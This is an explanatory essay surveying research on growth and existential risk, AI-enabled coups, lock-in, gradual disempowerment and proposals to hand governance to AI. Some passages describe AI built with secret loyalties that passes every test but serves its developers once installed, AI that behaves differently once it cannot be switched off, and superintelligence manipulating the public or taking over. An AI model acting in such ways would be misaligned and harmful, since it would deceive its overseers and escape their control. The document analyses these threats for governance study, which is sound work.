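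The planner doesn't need to care much about the distant future for people to have a chance of surviving forever. In the simulation, they have that chance even though they discount later years by 2 per cent a year. Aschenbrenner calculated with his earlier model that doubling people's consumption might increase their concern for safety about as much as cutting that rate from 2 to 1.4 per cent. Expected growth has a similar effect, since people will give up more today to protect a future they expect to be better.

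Survival is possible in this model only if gamma is above 1. At exactly 1, the hazard rate eventually falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of years elapsed. Catastrophe is still certain at that rate of decline, because the sum of 1/t over all future years is infinite.

The simulation starts in 1949, because a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible then. The hazard rate is about 0.1 per cent a year now and peaks at a little under 0.2 per cent around 2049. The chance of surviving from now on is about 65 per cent, and jumping forward ten years in technology raises that chance by only 0.7 percentage points. Less than a tenth of the remaining risk falls before the peak, because in the long run the hazard rate declines by only 0.4 per cent a year, taking about 170 years to halve.

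In the model, people also give up far more for safety than any society has. In the long run, the share of possible output that they consume halves about every 58 years. Living standards keep rising because technology grows faster than that share falls, but people eventually devote nearly everything they could produce to safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose the numbers partly to make a clear graph and do not offer them as a forecast. Their formulas still show that the optimism depends heavily on people responding very strongly to the danger.

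They also show how slowing growth could be fatal. If technology stopped growing at a steady percentage rate and instead rose in proportion to t⁵ or more slowly, where t is time in years, the hazard rate would fall too slowly for anyone to survive forever. Technology that rises with t⁵ still grows by 5 per cent a year after 100 years, but by only 0.5 per cent after 1,000.

### When experiments are the danger

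Both models assume that danger comes from living with a technology, as people have lived with nuclear missiles since the 1950s. Economists and philosophers call this state risk. Danger may also come from developing something new, such as switching on a machine that nobody understands. This is called step risk, or transition risk. *State vs. step risk* traces the distinction to Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

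Speed makes no difference to the simplest kind of transition risk. If ten experiments each have a 1 per cent chance of destroying the world, the chance of surviving all ten is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90 per cent, whether they take ten years or a thousand. The only way to reduce the risk is to run fewer experiments. The economist Charles Jones described technology this way in 2016 and compared it to Russian roulette. If all the danger were of this kind, permanent stagnation would be the safest choice.

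The pace of progress matters if running experiments at the same time is more dangerous than running them one after another. When they run at the same time, there may be too few specialists to check them all, and nobody can use the results of one to make the next safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner represent this by making yearly risk rise with the pace of progress raised to a power. If that power is 1, pace has no effect on total risk. If it is above 1, faster progress adds risk unless people take more precautions.

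Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that a planner who has already begun to spend on safety often takes enough extra precautions. With the simulation's values, the power at which acceleration becomes harmful rises from 1 to 5. This result is limited because it assumes that one safety measure protects against every experiment under way. Testing sewage for new viruses nearly fits that assumption, since it works equally well for one risky laboratory or fifty, but protective equipment doesn't, because every laboratory has to buy its own. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that their treatment of transition risk is far from thorough.

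In the 2024 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner concluded that acceleration typically raises risk only if policy fails badly or fast progress is itself dangerous. In the December 2025 version, which has the same title, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) instead ask which growth rate has the lowest total risk. They answer that this rate is usually positive and "may easily be high". Below it, faster progress makes people both richer and safer. According to a passage from the revised paper quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a commentary for business readers, the safest rate may be finite but is never zero if existing technology poses any danger.

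A small example shows why there can be a safest rate of technological growth. Suppose existing weapons add 0.1 per cent to the hazard rate however fast technology grows. Experiments add another 0.1 per cent when technology grows by 2 per cent a year, and doubling that growth rate makes them four times as dangerous per year. The table covers the period until technology has doubled.

| Growth per year | Years needed | Hazard per year | Chance of getting through |
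|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 139 | 0.106% | 86% |
| 1% | 69 | 0.125% | 92% |
| 2% | 35 | 0.2% | 93% |
| 4% | 17 | 0.5% | 92% |

Here 2 per cent is the safest rate. If existing weapons were four times as dangerous, the safest rate would double to 4 per cent, because there would be more reason to hurry. If they posed no danger, the safest rate would be zero. Nobody has measured either kind of danger well enough to say whether the world is growing faster or slower than the safest rate, so "typically positive" is a much weaker guide to policy than it may appear. 2PM went further than the revised paper supports when it advised leaders to be cautious by steering technological development and never by slowing it.

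### Safeguards that keep to the calendar

Faster progress can be fatal if safeguards improve with time rather than with technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner themselves give an example in which the hazard rate is technology multiplied by a safety factor that falls as 1/(1 + t)², however fast technology grows. If technology grows as (1 + t)ᵏ, survival is possible when k is below 1 but impossible when k is above 1.

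This example uses powers of 0.5 and 1.5, with the hazard rate scaled to start at 1 per cent a year.

| | Slower technology | Faster technology |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard rate in year t | 1% ÷ (1 + t)^1.5 | 1% ÷ (1 + t)^0.5 |
| Survival after about 100 years | 98% | 84% |
| Survival after about 10,000 years | 98% | 14% |
| Survival forever | 98% | 0% |

The hazard rate falls every year in both columns. In the faster world it falls too slowly to save people, though the yearly decline would give them good reason to think they were becoming safer.

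Many safeguards seem to depend partly on time that faster growth may not shorten. The treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons came 23 years after the first atomic bomb, and a richer world might not have negotiated it much sooner. Courts need cases before they can work out how a law applies, and rival governments need time to learn whether they can trust each other's inspectors. Research on vaccines or safer reactors, however, does speed up when science does. The effect of acceleration therefore depends partly on whether the scarcest safeguard is technical or political.

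### What the planner stands for

The models assume a planner who knows the hazard rate, governs the whole world and, even if impatient, wants what is best for its people. No such planner exists, so societies would have to rely on elections, courts, regulators, scientists and treaties to discover dangers, decide how much safety is worth paying for and make everyone comply. Whether growth leads to safety therefore depends partly on how well these institutions work. A world ruler with the planner's power would bring a risk of permanent tyranny, which the models leave out.

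Trammell and Aschenbrenner admit that policy may be far from optimal. They cite Shulman and Thornley, who argue that governments spend too little on preventing catastrophe, even by their own standards for other spending. Aschenbrenner also argued in his magazine essay that safety from extinction is a global public good, so each country has a reason to leave the cost to others.

Suppose the simulated world consists of ten equal countries, each of which considers only the danger to its own citizens. As a rough estimate, Trammell and Aschenbrenner's formulas imply that these countries would start spending on safety about 80 years later than a single planner would. The hazard rate would peak near 0.9 per cent, and the chance of survival would drop from 65 per cent to roughly 10 per cent. Even so, this selfishness between states would not make slower growth safer. Faster growth would still help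 a little, because each country would spend more on safety as it got richer.

Slower growth would lower the danger only under what Trammell and Aschenbrenner call an extreme policy failure, one severe and lasting enough to outweigh the benefits of growth. The clearest case would be a world that got richer without ever spending more on safety. For example, the hazard rate might start at 0.1 per cent and rise as fast as technology does.

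| Growth of technology per year | Survive 100 years | Survive 200 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 73% | 7% |
| 1% | 84% | 53% |
| None | 90% | 82% |

In this table, slower growth is better over any period, but every row eventually reaches zero. Delay would save such a world only if people used the extra time to repair their institutions.

A failure of this kind might be a regulator that served the industry it was supposed to inspect, as Japan's nuclear regulator did before Fukushima, and was never replaced. It might be a dictator with a private shelter, whose few supporters gained from a dangerous programme and whose officials hid its accidents. Voters could also cause one by continuing to ignore prevention however rich they became. Liberal institutions matter here mainly because they make a failure less likely to last. Japan replaced its regulator, though only after the accident.

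Models with a single planner also leave out competition between firms. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model companies racing to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI able to do most intellectual work. Above a certain market size, the companies keep racing even though they expect success to leave them worse off. More wealth would not make such companies more careful, since each expects another to go ahead anyway.

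### Thorstad's doubts about a safe future

The philosopher David Thorstad questions whether there is a safe stage to reach. Many people who worry about extinction believe we are in a "time of perils", when the risk is high but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there. Thorstad argues that they rely on this belief much more than they realise and have little evidence for it.

He first assumes that the risk is constant. If humanity has a 20 per cent chance of extinction in every century, it can expect to complete four more centuries on average. Removing this century's risk would raise the average to five. At 10 per cent the average would be nine, and removing this century's risk would still add only one century. High risk therefore doesn't by itself make prevention enormously valuable, because another disaster is likely to follow soon. But if the risk falls to 0.1 per cent after this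 century, the average is 800 centuries, and removing this century's 20 per cent risk adds another 200.

Much therefore depends on whether the risk will fall and stay low. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of *High Risk, Low Reward*, Thorstad considers three reasons to expect this and finds none convincing. The first is that humanity's wisdom will catch up with its power, a claim he says nobody has stated precisely. The second is that people will settle other planets, but that would give little protection from a hostile AI and may come too late for the present danger. The third is Aschenbrenner's Kuznets curve. Thorstad objects that in the 2020 version of that model the danger comes from consumption, whereas the worst risks probably come from technology itself. Giving up an existing invention is much harder than consuming less.

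Trammell and Aschenbrenner think their newer model avoids this criticism, because technology now raises the hazard rate directly and the planner can still lower it. This answers the objection about consumption but doesn't settle whether any amount of spending could make the worst technologies safe. They assume it could, since in their formula the hazard rate always falls when people put all the gains from new technology into safety. In his essay, Aschenbrenner concedes that this assumption may be false and that, as Bostrom fears, weapons may be too easy to build for any safety effort to succeed. He replies that people should act as if the assumption were true, because if it is false, nothing they do could secure a long future.

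The reply has some force for people who care only about the very long run. Most people would also care whether civilisation lasted another 1,000 years or another 100, and in a world that can never become safe, faster growth could well shorten its survival by that much. Defenders of the time of perils could better answer Thorstad's demand for evidence by arguing that a high risk lasting many centuries would be just as strange as a temporary one. If the present danger comes from a few recent inventions, it is at least plausible that people will either learn to control them or be killed by them.

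### Jones on how much risk AI is worth

Jones applied similar reasoning to AI in *The AI Dilemma* (2024). He asked how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for faster growth if they can stop using the AI at any time. In his simplest example, AI raises consumption by 10 per cent a year and carries a 1 per cent chance of extinction each year. Dividing the growth rate by the risk gives ten, so society should keep using the AI until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. In the United States today, a year of life is worth about six times a year's consumption.

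The answer depends heavily on gamma. If gamma is 1, society should use the AI for 40 years, which would raise consumption about 55-fold with a 67 per cent chance of survival. If gamma is 2, society should stop after about four and a half years, with consumption up by 57 per cent and a 96 per cent chance of survival. With gamma at 2, even infinite consumption would justify a risk of only about 14 per cent, because rich people gain little from consuming more. *AI acceleration*, a newsletter that favours faster progress, reports Jones's main exception, which is that people might accept more risk if AI could help them live longer, because that benefit would directly offset the danger of dying.

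Jones recommends stopping and Trammell and Aschenbrenner usually recommend speeding up, although both analyses find that richer people should want more safety. They disagree largely because they make different assumptions about what happens after a halt. Jones assumes that society is safe once it stops using the AI, while Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that existing weapons and viruses still endanger it. If AI is much more dangerous than everything else, Jones's assumption is closer to the truth for the next few decades. If AI could also protect people from engineered diseases or nuclear war, a halt would give up that protection, which his simplest model leaves out.

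### Speeding up protection first

In the models of general acceleration, every technology speeds up together, but governments don't have to treat every technology alike. Trammell and Aschenbrenner expect that supporting vaccines while discouraging research that helps people engineer pathogens may reduce the risk of pandemics more than changing the pace of all science. In the example with a hazard rate of 0.2 per cent a year for 100 years, a safeguard that halved the rate after ten years would raise survival from 82 to 90 per cent. Passing through the whole period at twice the pace would raise survival about as much, but it would also speed up the dangerous discoveries. Defensive technologies such as clean indoor air would be safeguards of this kind.

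Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, works out what putting protection first might mean for a company building frontier AI. He separates the danger of operating a powerful model from the danger of developing a stronger one. Spreading the same advances over more months increases the first danger and leaves the second unchanged. Slowing down therefore increases the total danger unless the company uses the extra time to learn how to make its models safer.

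In Gan's scenario, the company first puts all its computing power into safety research and then follows its original development plan, up to a year late. Because computing power quadruples in a year, development that would have taken half of the company's computers on the original schedule needs only an eighth of them a year later, and safety researchers can use much of the rest. Gan estimates an 8 per cent chance of permanently losing control of AI under a policy of this kind, compared with 75 per cent at full speed. Customers would lose about 13 per cent of the value of the company's services over five years.

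The 75 per cent figure comes from an example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Nobody has measured how much a month of research improves safety, so Gan fitted the rest of his scenario to the group's judgments. By his central guess, halving the danger takes 2.9 months of research using all the company's computers. To stay below his limit on monthly risk, the company would have to halve the danger almost six times, which would take about 17 months. If research were much less productive than Gan assumes, or its results did not carry over to stronger models, a year's delay would not be enough.

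## Whether democracy survives machines that replace workers and soldiers, 2022–2026

Even if safety research lets people keep control of AI, a small group could use it to rule everyone else. Rulers have always needed other people to work, pay taxes and fight, and those people could strike, refuse to pay or desert. If machines replaced these workers, taxpayers and soldiers, a government might be able to ignore nearly the whole population.

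In *These Parchment Barriers*, Dean Ball, who heads a research team at OpenAI, warns that autonomous weapons may soon let governments use force without willing soldiers or police, and that data centres may supply the revenue that now comes from people's work. Citizens might still vote, and their constitution might still guarantee their freedom, but they would have little left to bargain with. The title comes from James Madison, who doubted in 1788 that written limits on power would be enough to prevent tyranny.

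### Why rulers shared power

*Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026) reviews historians' and economists' explanations for the spread of the vote. Governments that wanted large armies needed willing recruits and higher taxes, and offered political rights in return. Most European countries introduced universal suffrage around the time of a major war. Industrial employers came to depend on educated workers. Where inequality was falling, the rich had less to fear from poor voters, who would gain less by taxing them. Von Knebel concludes that the automation of work and the inequality it may cause are the greatest threats to democracy, and that automated armies and cheaper repression would add to them.

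This history supports the worry less firmly than it seems. India gave every adult the vote in 1950, when fewer than one in five people could read, so a demand for educated workers cannot explain its democracy. Britain and the United States stopped conscripting soldiers decades ago and kept holding free elections. Law, habit and belief evidently help a democracy outlast the conditions that produced it, but no democracy has yet had an army or a police force without people in it.

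Soldiers and police can affect the outcome of a political crisis within hours. When South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024 and sent troops against the legislature, legislators voted down the declaration. The Constitutional Court later found that soldiers and police had carried out their orders half-heartedly, which gave parliament time to vote, a delay that machines built to obey the president would not have caused.

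### Coups with loyal machines

A coup usually takes many helpers, and any of them may refuse or warn the government. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let a handful of people, or even one, carry out a coup, including in an established democracy.

| Source of danger | How a small group would use it | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Open loyalty | A president or general replaces officials and soldiers with AI that obeys him alone | Rules that AI must follow the law and refuse to help with a coup |
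| Secret loyalty | Developers build AI that passes every test but serves them once an army has installed it | Outside audits, and several independent suppliers for important systems |
| Exclusive access | Company leaders or officials keep for themselves an AI far better than people at hacking, strategy or weapons design | Sharing the best systems among several institutions, and closer oversight of AI projects |

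Coup plotters could turn the existing army against the government or build their own force. An elected leader could also remove legal checks gradually, much as Orbán did in Hungary, but with AI would need to find and reward fewer loyal officials.

Secret loyalties are especially worrying because AI systems help to build their successors, so one corrupted model might corrupt the next. Using several suppliers would help only if they were independent. With three independent suppliers, each with a 10 per cent chance of being corrupt, a plotter who needed two of them would have about a 3 per cent chance of success. If all three built their systems on the same underlying model, that chance would rise to 10 per cent.

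A supplier's own terms can also act as a safeguard, though a weak one. In Persuasion's *Dean Ball on Who Should Control AI*, Ball recounts a dispute between Anthropic and the U.S. Department of War. Anthropic's contract ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that choose and kill people without human involvement. Officials wanted looser terms, and when Anthropic kept those two limits, they cancelled the contract and labelled its AI a risk to the military's supply chain. They remained free to look for another company that would accept looser terms.

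The blog post *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* (2026) goes further. It argues that once artificial superintelligence (ASI), an AI far more capable than any person, is built, democracy would continue only for as long as whoever controlled the machine allowed it. It would make little difference whether the country that built it had been free. In the post's example, DARPA, a U.S. military research agency, builds the first ASI, and the project's head decides to seize power. If the president sends troops to capture the data centres, the ASI defeats them, and Congress is even less able to stop the takeover.

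The post considers two ways out. In one, AI improves slowly and many people have it, so that no new generation is strong enough to overpower all the copies of the last. As a rough illustration, suppose strength is the amount of computing power multiplied by how well the AI uses it. A developer with a share *s* of the world's computing power could then defeat everyone else only if its new AI were more than

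(1 − s) ÷ s

times as effective as theirs. With 5 per cent of the computing power it would need an advantage of 19 times, but with 25 per cent an advantage of three times would be enough. Wide distribution would also put dangerous abilities in more hands, and the post doubts that the trade is worth making.

The other option is a superintelligence that itself protects people's rights and refuses any order to violate them. Its designers would have to make it resist correction on this point, so they could not fix a mistake in how they had defined those rights. A small group would still control its training. According to the post, laws could open the training to public audit, but it is not at all obvious how to pass or enforce them.

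Readers of the post raised several objections. One was that Oppenheimer did not use the atomic bomb to take over the United States. The comparison is weak, because he lacked the aircraft and crews needed to use it. A better objection is that officials would probably notice that a project was close to such power and take control of it early, but this would only move the danger from the project's director to the president. A third objection is that the example of a single project leaves out the possibility that several superintelligences would exist and keep one another in check.

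Much AI safety research aims to make AI do what its operators want. According to *symbiosis not alignment as the goal for liberal democracies*, even success could be catastrophic, because it would concentrate power in the operators and somebody would eventually abuse it. The essay suggests that democracies might instead develop AI over generations, as a partner to society that no operator fully commands. That would make a coup less likely, but it could also leave nobody able to control the AI.

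### Rule without an end

Caplan had listed the deaths of leaders as one of the things that end totalitarian rule. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argued in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022) that artificial general intelligence could let a regime keep its founders' aims long after their deaths.

A machine's goals can be stored as data, copied exactly and compared. Suppose an institution keeps five copies of a rule, each with a 1 per cent chance of becoming corrupted between checks, and restores whatever version most of them agree on. The chance that a majority are corrupted at the same time is about 1 in 100,000, and more copies would lower it further. Machines with these goals could also govern, fight and police one another without ageing. Finnveden and colleagues conclude that an institution could pursue almost any set of values for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions.

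They claim that this would be technically possible, not that it will probably happen. It requires AI that reliably does what its makers intend, and an institution that no rival can challenge by force or economic pressure. The values it preserved might be a tyrant's or a compromise among most of the world's powers. *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* recognises that even a permanent liberal democracy would have a drawback, since it would prevent people from ever adopting a better system.

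### Losing influence without a coup

Citizens might become powerless without anyone planning it. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people largely because they depend on people's participation. As AI replaces that participation, these systems may gradually stop doing what people want.

The process could begin with ordinary competition. OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, a lecture in which Ball gives his own views, describes a hypothetical company whose AI does the research, negotiates the contracts and decides what to invest in. If human managers only slow it down, the owners have a strong reason to stop them from interfering, and owners who don't will lose business to those who do. Once this happens across the economy, most people earn little, so companies have less reason to make what most people want. Governments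 raise their money from AI companies, so they have less reason to educate citizens or listen to them. The companies can use their wealth to resist new laws, while AI produces more of the news and entertainment that shape public opinion. Each of these changes makes the others harder to reverse.

Benjamin Boudreaux and Alvin Moon of RAND, an American research institute, have modelled how groups might lose control of their decisions. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?*, Boudreaux describes three ways this could happen. An organisation may automate people out of a decision, or add AI systems to the group that decides. The subtlest way is for AI to choose which options people see. A minister who picks one of three policies may feel in charge, even though an AI discarded 97 others before she saw them. Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override AI advice,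 how long they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision the AI handles. These measures could give some warning, but people might also rarely override advice because it is good.

Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, expect AI to threaten the narrow corridor between an overpowering state and an overpowering society by pushing countries towards either side. Officials now use their own judgement in many individual cases, and some refuse unlawful orders. AI could apply a ruler's instructions in every office at once and watch the whole population, which would push a country towards despotism. If private groups gained the same abilities before the government did, they could evade its laws and provide services it could not match, and the state might lose the authority to govern. Bullock and colleagues recommend technical safeguards, human oversight of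 automated agencies and regulation that can adapt. Their argument is plausible in both directions, so it does not predict which way any particular country will go.

### Goldstein and Salib's reply

*Liberalism Forever*, which appeared in August 2026, is the fullest defence of liberal institutions against these fears. Goldstein and Salib ask whether five standard arguments for democracy would still hold given advanced AI, enormous economic growth and the settlement of space.

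| Argument for democracy | How it works | Its strength in the far future |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Voting pools what many people know | Weaker, because individuals will have better predictions anyway |
| Public goods | A leader who needs many supporters buys things that benefit everyone | About the same |
| Commitment | Votes for the poor make the promises of the rich believable, which prevents revolutions | Uncertain, but possibly stronger |
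| Error correction | Voters can remove bad rulers without violence | Stronger, because policy will be more uncertain and bad rulers could last longer |
| Compromise | People with different values can share a government | Stronger, because future minds may differ more and conflict may do more harm |

The argument from knowledge goes back to the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet. If 101 people each have a 60 per cent chance of being right, and their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 98 per cent of the time. If AI advice made each of them right 99 per cent of the time, voting could add at most one percentage point. It may matter more that people who all consult the same AI will tend to make the same mistakes, and then the majority is no more likely to be right than the AI.

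The argument from commitment comes from Acemoglu and Robinson. Suppose the poor could gain 30 units by revolting this year. The rich offer them 10 units a year, but the threat of revolt will soon pass, and the poor expect the payments to stop when it does. A single payment of 10 is worth less than 30, so they revolt. If the rich give them the vote instead, the poor can keep the payments going, and after four years they will have received 40 units, more than they would have gained by revolting.

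This argument would fail if a government could crush any revolt. Goldstein and Salib reply that technology may strengthen rebels as well as police. If weapons become as cheap as Bostrom feared, rulers may have more to fear from their citizens than they do now. Goldstein and Salib add that AI systems with their own goals might make demands that rulers would have to satisfy. Either possibility could preserve a ruler's reason to bargain, but rebels with such weapons could destroy far more than a government, and a government facing a revolt by its own AI would have lost control of that AI.

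Goldstein and Salib argue that Finnveden and colleagues assume the hardest part of lock-in, the emergence of a dominant institution with unchallenged military and economic power. Permanent rule requires such an institution, but none has ever existed, and elections, separate branches of government and individual rights are meant to stop one from emerging. It is also unclear why many groups with different values would agree to create one when they could bargain through contracts and laws that they can later change.

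This is a strong reply to anyone who treats lock-in as a purely technical matter. It is less convincing as a reply to the whole worry, because *AI-Enabled Coups* describes how a small group might gain such power inside one country without other countries' agreement. How that country would then come to dominate the world is still mostly speculation.

### Oil states and AI taxes

Kulveit and colleagues compare a government that lives on AI profits to a rentier state, which gets its income from a resource such as oil and so has little need of its citizens. Goldstein and Salib think this comparison misreads the theory of rentier states. They cite the economist Hazem Beblawi, who counted a state as rentier only if its income came from abroad and only a small part of the population helped produce it. Gulf governments own their oil, sell it to foreigners and need few citizens to extract it.

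By contrast, a government that taxed privately owned AI would depend on the owners to run their machines and pay the tax, and they could threaten to stop. Goldstein and Salib also point to Norway, which has great oil wealth and a government that still responds to voters. Norway is an encouraging example, but it was a democracy before it found oil, and its government still relies on human workers, soldiers and police.

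They expect voters who lose their jobs to demand redistribution and democracies to provide it. Suppose an economy produces 100 units, of which 95 go to the owners of AI and 5 to everyone else as wages. A 50 per cent tax on AI income, paid out to the public, would raise ordinary people's share to 52.5 units. Companies would then have good reason to make what people want, even if machines did nearly all the work.

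People may also keep earning more than pessimists expect. Suppose that in an hour, an AI can produce either $1,000 worth of research or 50 letters, while a person can write five letters. The person's hour of work frees a tenth of an hour of the AI's time, worth $100, so an employer could gain by paying any wage below that. This depends on AI time staying scarce. If companies can run as many copies as they like for $1 an hour, the person's hour is worth only 10 cents. Goldstein and Salib accept that wages could also collapse if AI and people compete for the same scarce inputs, such as energy or land. Even good wages would not give workers much political power if the economy could easily run without them.

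### A gamble on benevolent rulers

The philosopher William MacAskill has proposed aiming for a society whose expected value is at least half that of the best achievable future. Goldstein and Salib use his threshold to show why such a target could mislead people. Someone who expects liberal institutions to waste most of humanity's potential might prefer to let a few wise people take over, though MacAskill does not propose a coup.

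They imagine a small group of good people who try to end democracy and rule indefinitely. The group has only a 20 per cent chance of success, but if it succeeds, society reaches 50 per cent of the greatest possible value. Keeping markets and democracy instead guarantees 45 per cent of that value.

| Strategy | Chance of success | Value if it succeeds | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolent takeover | 20% | 50% | 10% |
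| Liberal institutions | 100% | 45% | 45% |

Only the takeover can reach the threshold of 50 per cent, but its average value is less than a quarter of the alternative's. It would be the better choice only if the would-be rulers had more than a 90 per cent chance of success. The example also gives failure a value of zero, although a failed attempt could leave behind a tyranny worse than nothing.

The weak figure is the 100 per cent chance that liberal institutions survive. If *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* is right, they are unlikely to. At a 20 per cent chance of survival, their expected value would be 9 per cent, slightly below that of the takeover. Their expected value is higher than the takeover's when their chance of survival is above about 22 per cent. The calculation is therefore a good argument against giving up a democracy that is likely to last, but it cannot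 show that democracy will last.

### Enforcing elections when soldiers are machines

The most serious gap in this defence is enforcement. Voters who lose their jobs could elect a government that taxes or even seizes the AI companies, and Goldstein and Salib think this would be politically easy if one company owned all the AI. But somebody has to carry out the voters' decision. If a defeated president commands an army of machines that follow his orders, he needs the support only of the few people who could switch them off, however many citizens voted against him, so he can reward those few and neglect everyone else.

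A country could require several officials to approve any order to its machines. If five officials each had a 10 per cent chance of joining a plot, independently of the others, the chance of all five joining would be 1 in 100,000. But they might belong to the same party, fear the same leader or expect to share the rewards, which would make agreement far more likely. Courts and legislatures would also need their own experts to check that the machines obeyed the rule.

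Foreign threats may push democracies to take the risk. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in February that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deployed them first. A democracy that automated its army to resist a foreign dictatorship could lose one of its protections against dictatorship at home.

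Ownership could also become concentrated before governments adjust taxes. Suppose the owners of AI companies start with 5 per cent of a country's wealth and double it every year, while everyone else's wealth stays the same. They would own 46 per cent after four years and 77 per cent after six. Goldstein and Salib cite the break-up of the oil company Standard Oil as proof that democracies can deal with concentrated economic power. But Standard Oil controlled about nine-tenths of American refining by around 1880, Congress did not pass its first law against monopolies until 1890, and the company was not broken up until 1911. A similar delay could be fatal to democracy if wealth grew this fast and its owners could buy influence over the legislature.

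Goldstein and Salib accept that much depends on who owns the AI. Democracy would work very differently with one government-owned system than with a few competing companies, many cheap models or billions of AI agents that owned themselves. They argue that taxes and redistribution would help spread ownership. Such taxes would help once they existed, but the people who already owned the AI would gain the most from blocking them.

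### Votes for machines that can be copied

Goldstein and Salib's main case study is the problem elections would face if AI systems ever gained political rights. Raising a new human voter takes about 18 years, and parents have little control over how their children vote, but a company could copy an AI in moments and choose its opinions. If each AI had one vote, machines would soon outnumber people, and whoever could afford the most computers could buy the election.

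Goldstein and Salib suggest that the law could deny votes to AI systems that serve particular people, since their votes would only duplicate those of their owners. It could limit how many copies anyone makes, or require each new copy to have randomly varied opinions or to hold basic liberal values. It could also cap AI systems' combined share of the vote. Ordinary majorities could repeal such limits, so Goldstein and Salib would put many of them in a constitution.

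A cap would still leave machines with considerable influence. If AI systems held 20 per cent of the votes and voted together, as copies of one model might well do, their candidate would need only about 38 per cent of human votes to win. The rule about AI systems that serve particular people would also require officials to distinguish machines with their own opinions from those trained to express their owners' opinions. The simplest protection is to give AI no votes, but that may be unjust if some AI systems turn out to have interests that matter morally, a possibility Goldstein and Salib leave open.

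### Giving governing roles to AI

Some people who fear that humans will misuse powerful AI would rather give part of governing to the AI itself. They distinguish this from the idea that machines should replace humanity. In their view, a government exists to serve people, so people would be right to choose an AI that could serve them better and more honestly than a politician.

The mildest version would make machine soldiers loyal to the constitution instead of to any commander, so that a president could not use them for a coup. Democracies already have a similar protection, since human soldiers often refuse to attack a government they believe in. But an army that judges for itself what the constitution requires can also be dangerous. Turkey's officers saw themselves as guardians of the republic, and they overthrew elected governments in 1960 and 1980.

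In a bolder version, an AI could stand for president. In another, every citizen would have an AI representative that learned her opinions, studied each bill and negotiated with other citizens' representatives, and she could overrule it. This might produce better laws than busy voters or self-interested politicians do, but it would also give great power to whoever built the representatives. If one company supplied 60 per cent of them, and a slight bias made one in twenty of those switch its vote to the side the bias favoured, 3 per cent of all votes would switch. The gap between the two sides would change by six percentage points, enough to decide many elections.

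*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, by the pseudonymous Bentham's Bulldog (2026), goes further and argues for giving most high-stakes decisions to AI, but only after people have aligned and thoroughly tested it. The AI's values would change as it thought about ethics, and the writer hopes this would let it correct moral errors that people share. Its values could also change for the worse, and tests run while people can still switch it off may not reveal how it would behave once they could not.

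The argument became public in November 2026, when Mills reported, citing unnamed sources, that some Anthropic employees believed humanity would hand authority to superintelligent AI and in many cases should. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, and OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, had already spoken against giving up human control, without naming Anthropic. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei had often called for human control and that the company trained its AI not to undermine it.

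Amodei rejected the report the same day. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, quotes him as saying that society should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security". According to the longer text in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*, he thinks people have a right to govern themselves even if an autocrat would make better decisions, and that this argument applies equally to government by AI.

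He separates government from particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a drug, where he often favours automation. The distinction is reasonable but hard to apply when a task also involves exercising public power, such as deciding who gets a hospital bed or which suspects await trial in prison. Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* mentioned, as one possibility among several, an economy in which AI systems give out resources according to a judgement based on human values, which would be much closer to governing than to driving a car.

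Ball objects to a handover for a different reason. He argues that people built civilisation and should therefore keep the leading role in it, even if AI also takes part. The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI* supports his conclusion but criticises his remedies, which by its account include restricting knowledge of AI to a trusted few and perhaps nationalising the industry. Those few would have the kind of concentrated power that Ball warns against.

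Goldstein and Salib would let a superintelligent adviser propose policies and argue for them in public, but give it no special power to impose them. They doubt the adviser would change much, because it might fail to persuade people to accept unfamiliar values. A reader of *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* feared instead that a superintelligence could easily manipulate the public without breaking any law. If that reader is right, keeping AI out of office would not be enough to keep people in charge.

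*Being Against Handoverism* opposes a handover but finds every familiar alternative either worse or too unstable to last. It argues that AI companies talk about democratic control but have no workable plan for keeping it once their systems are much more capable than people. The only alternative it considers no worse is not building superintelligent AI, which would require restraint from the companies and governments competing to build it.

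## Whether rivals can agree to slow a technology race, 2023–2026

Rivals may all want to slow down and still race, because each fears what will happen if it stops and the others don't. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi gives the spread of farming as an early example. The first farmers were sicker and worse fed than hunter-gatherers, but farming supported more people on the same land, so farmers tended to win when the two fought over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers had to move away, take up farming or die. Probably few people would have chosen this outcome, but nobody had the power to choose a different one.

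Assadi thinks it is hard to see how people could escape such pressures without a world government, strong coordination between many parties, or defences so good that each community can ignore its rivals. If we give these invented chances of 10, 40 and 20 per cent, each assuming that the earlier ones have failed, the chance that none of them happens is 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.8, or about 43 per cent. A lot depends on coordination, since a world government could become a permanent tyranny and good defences may come too late.

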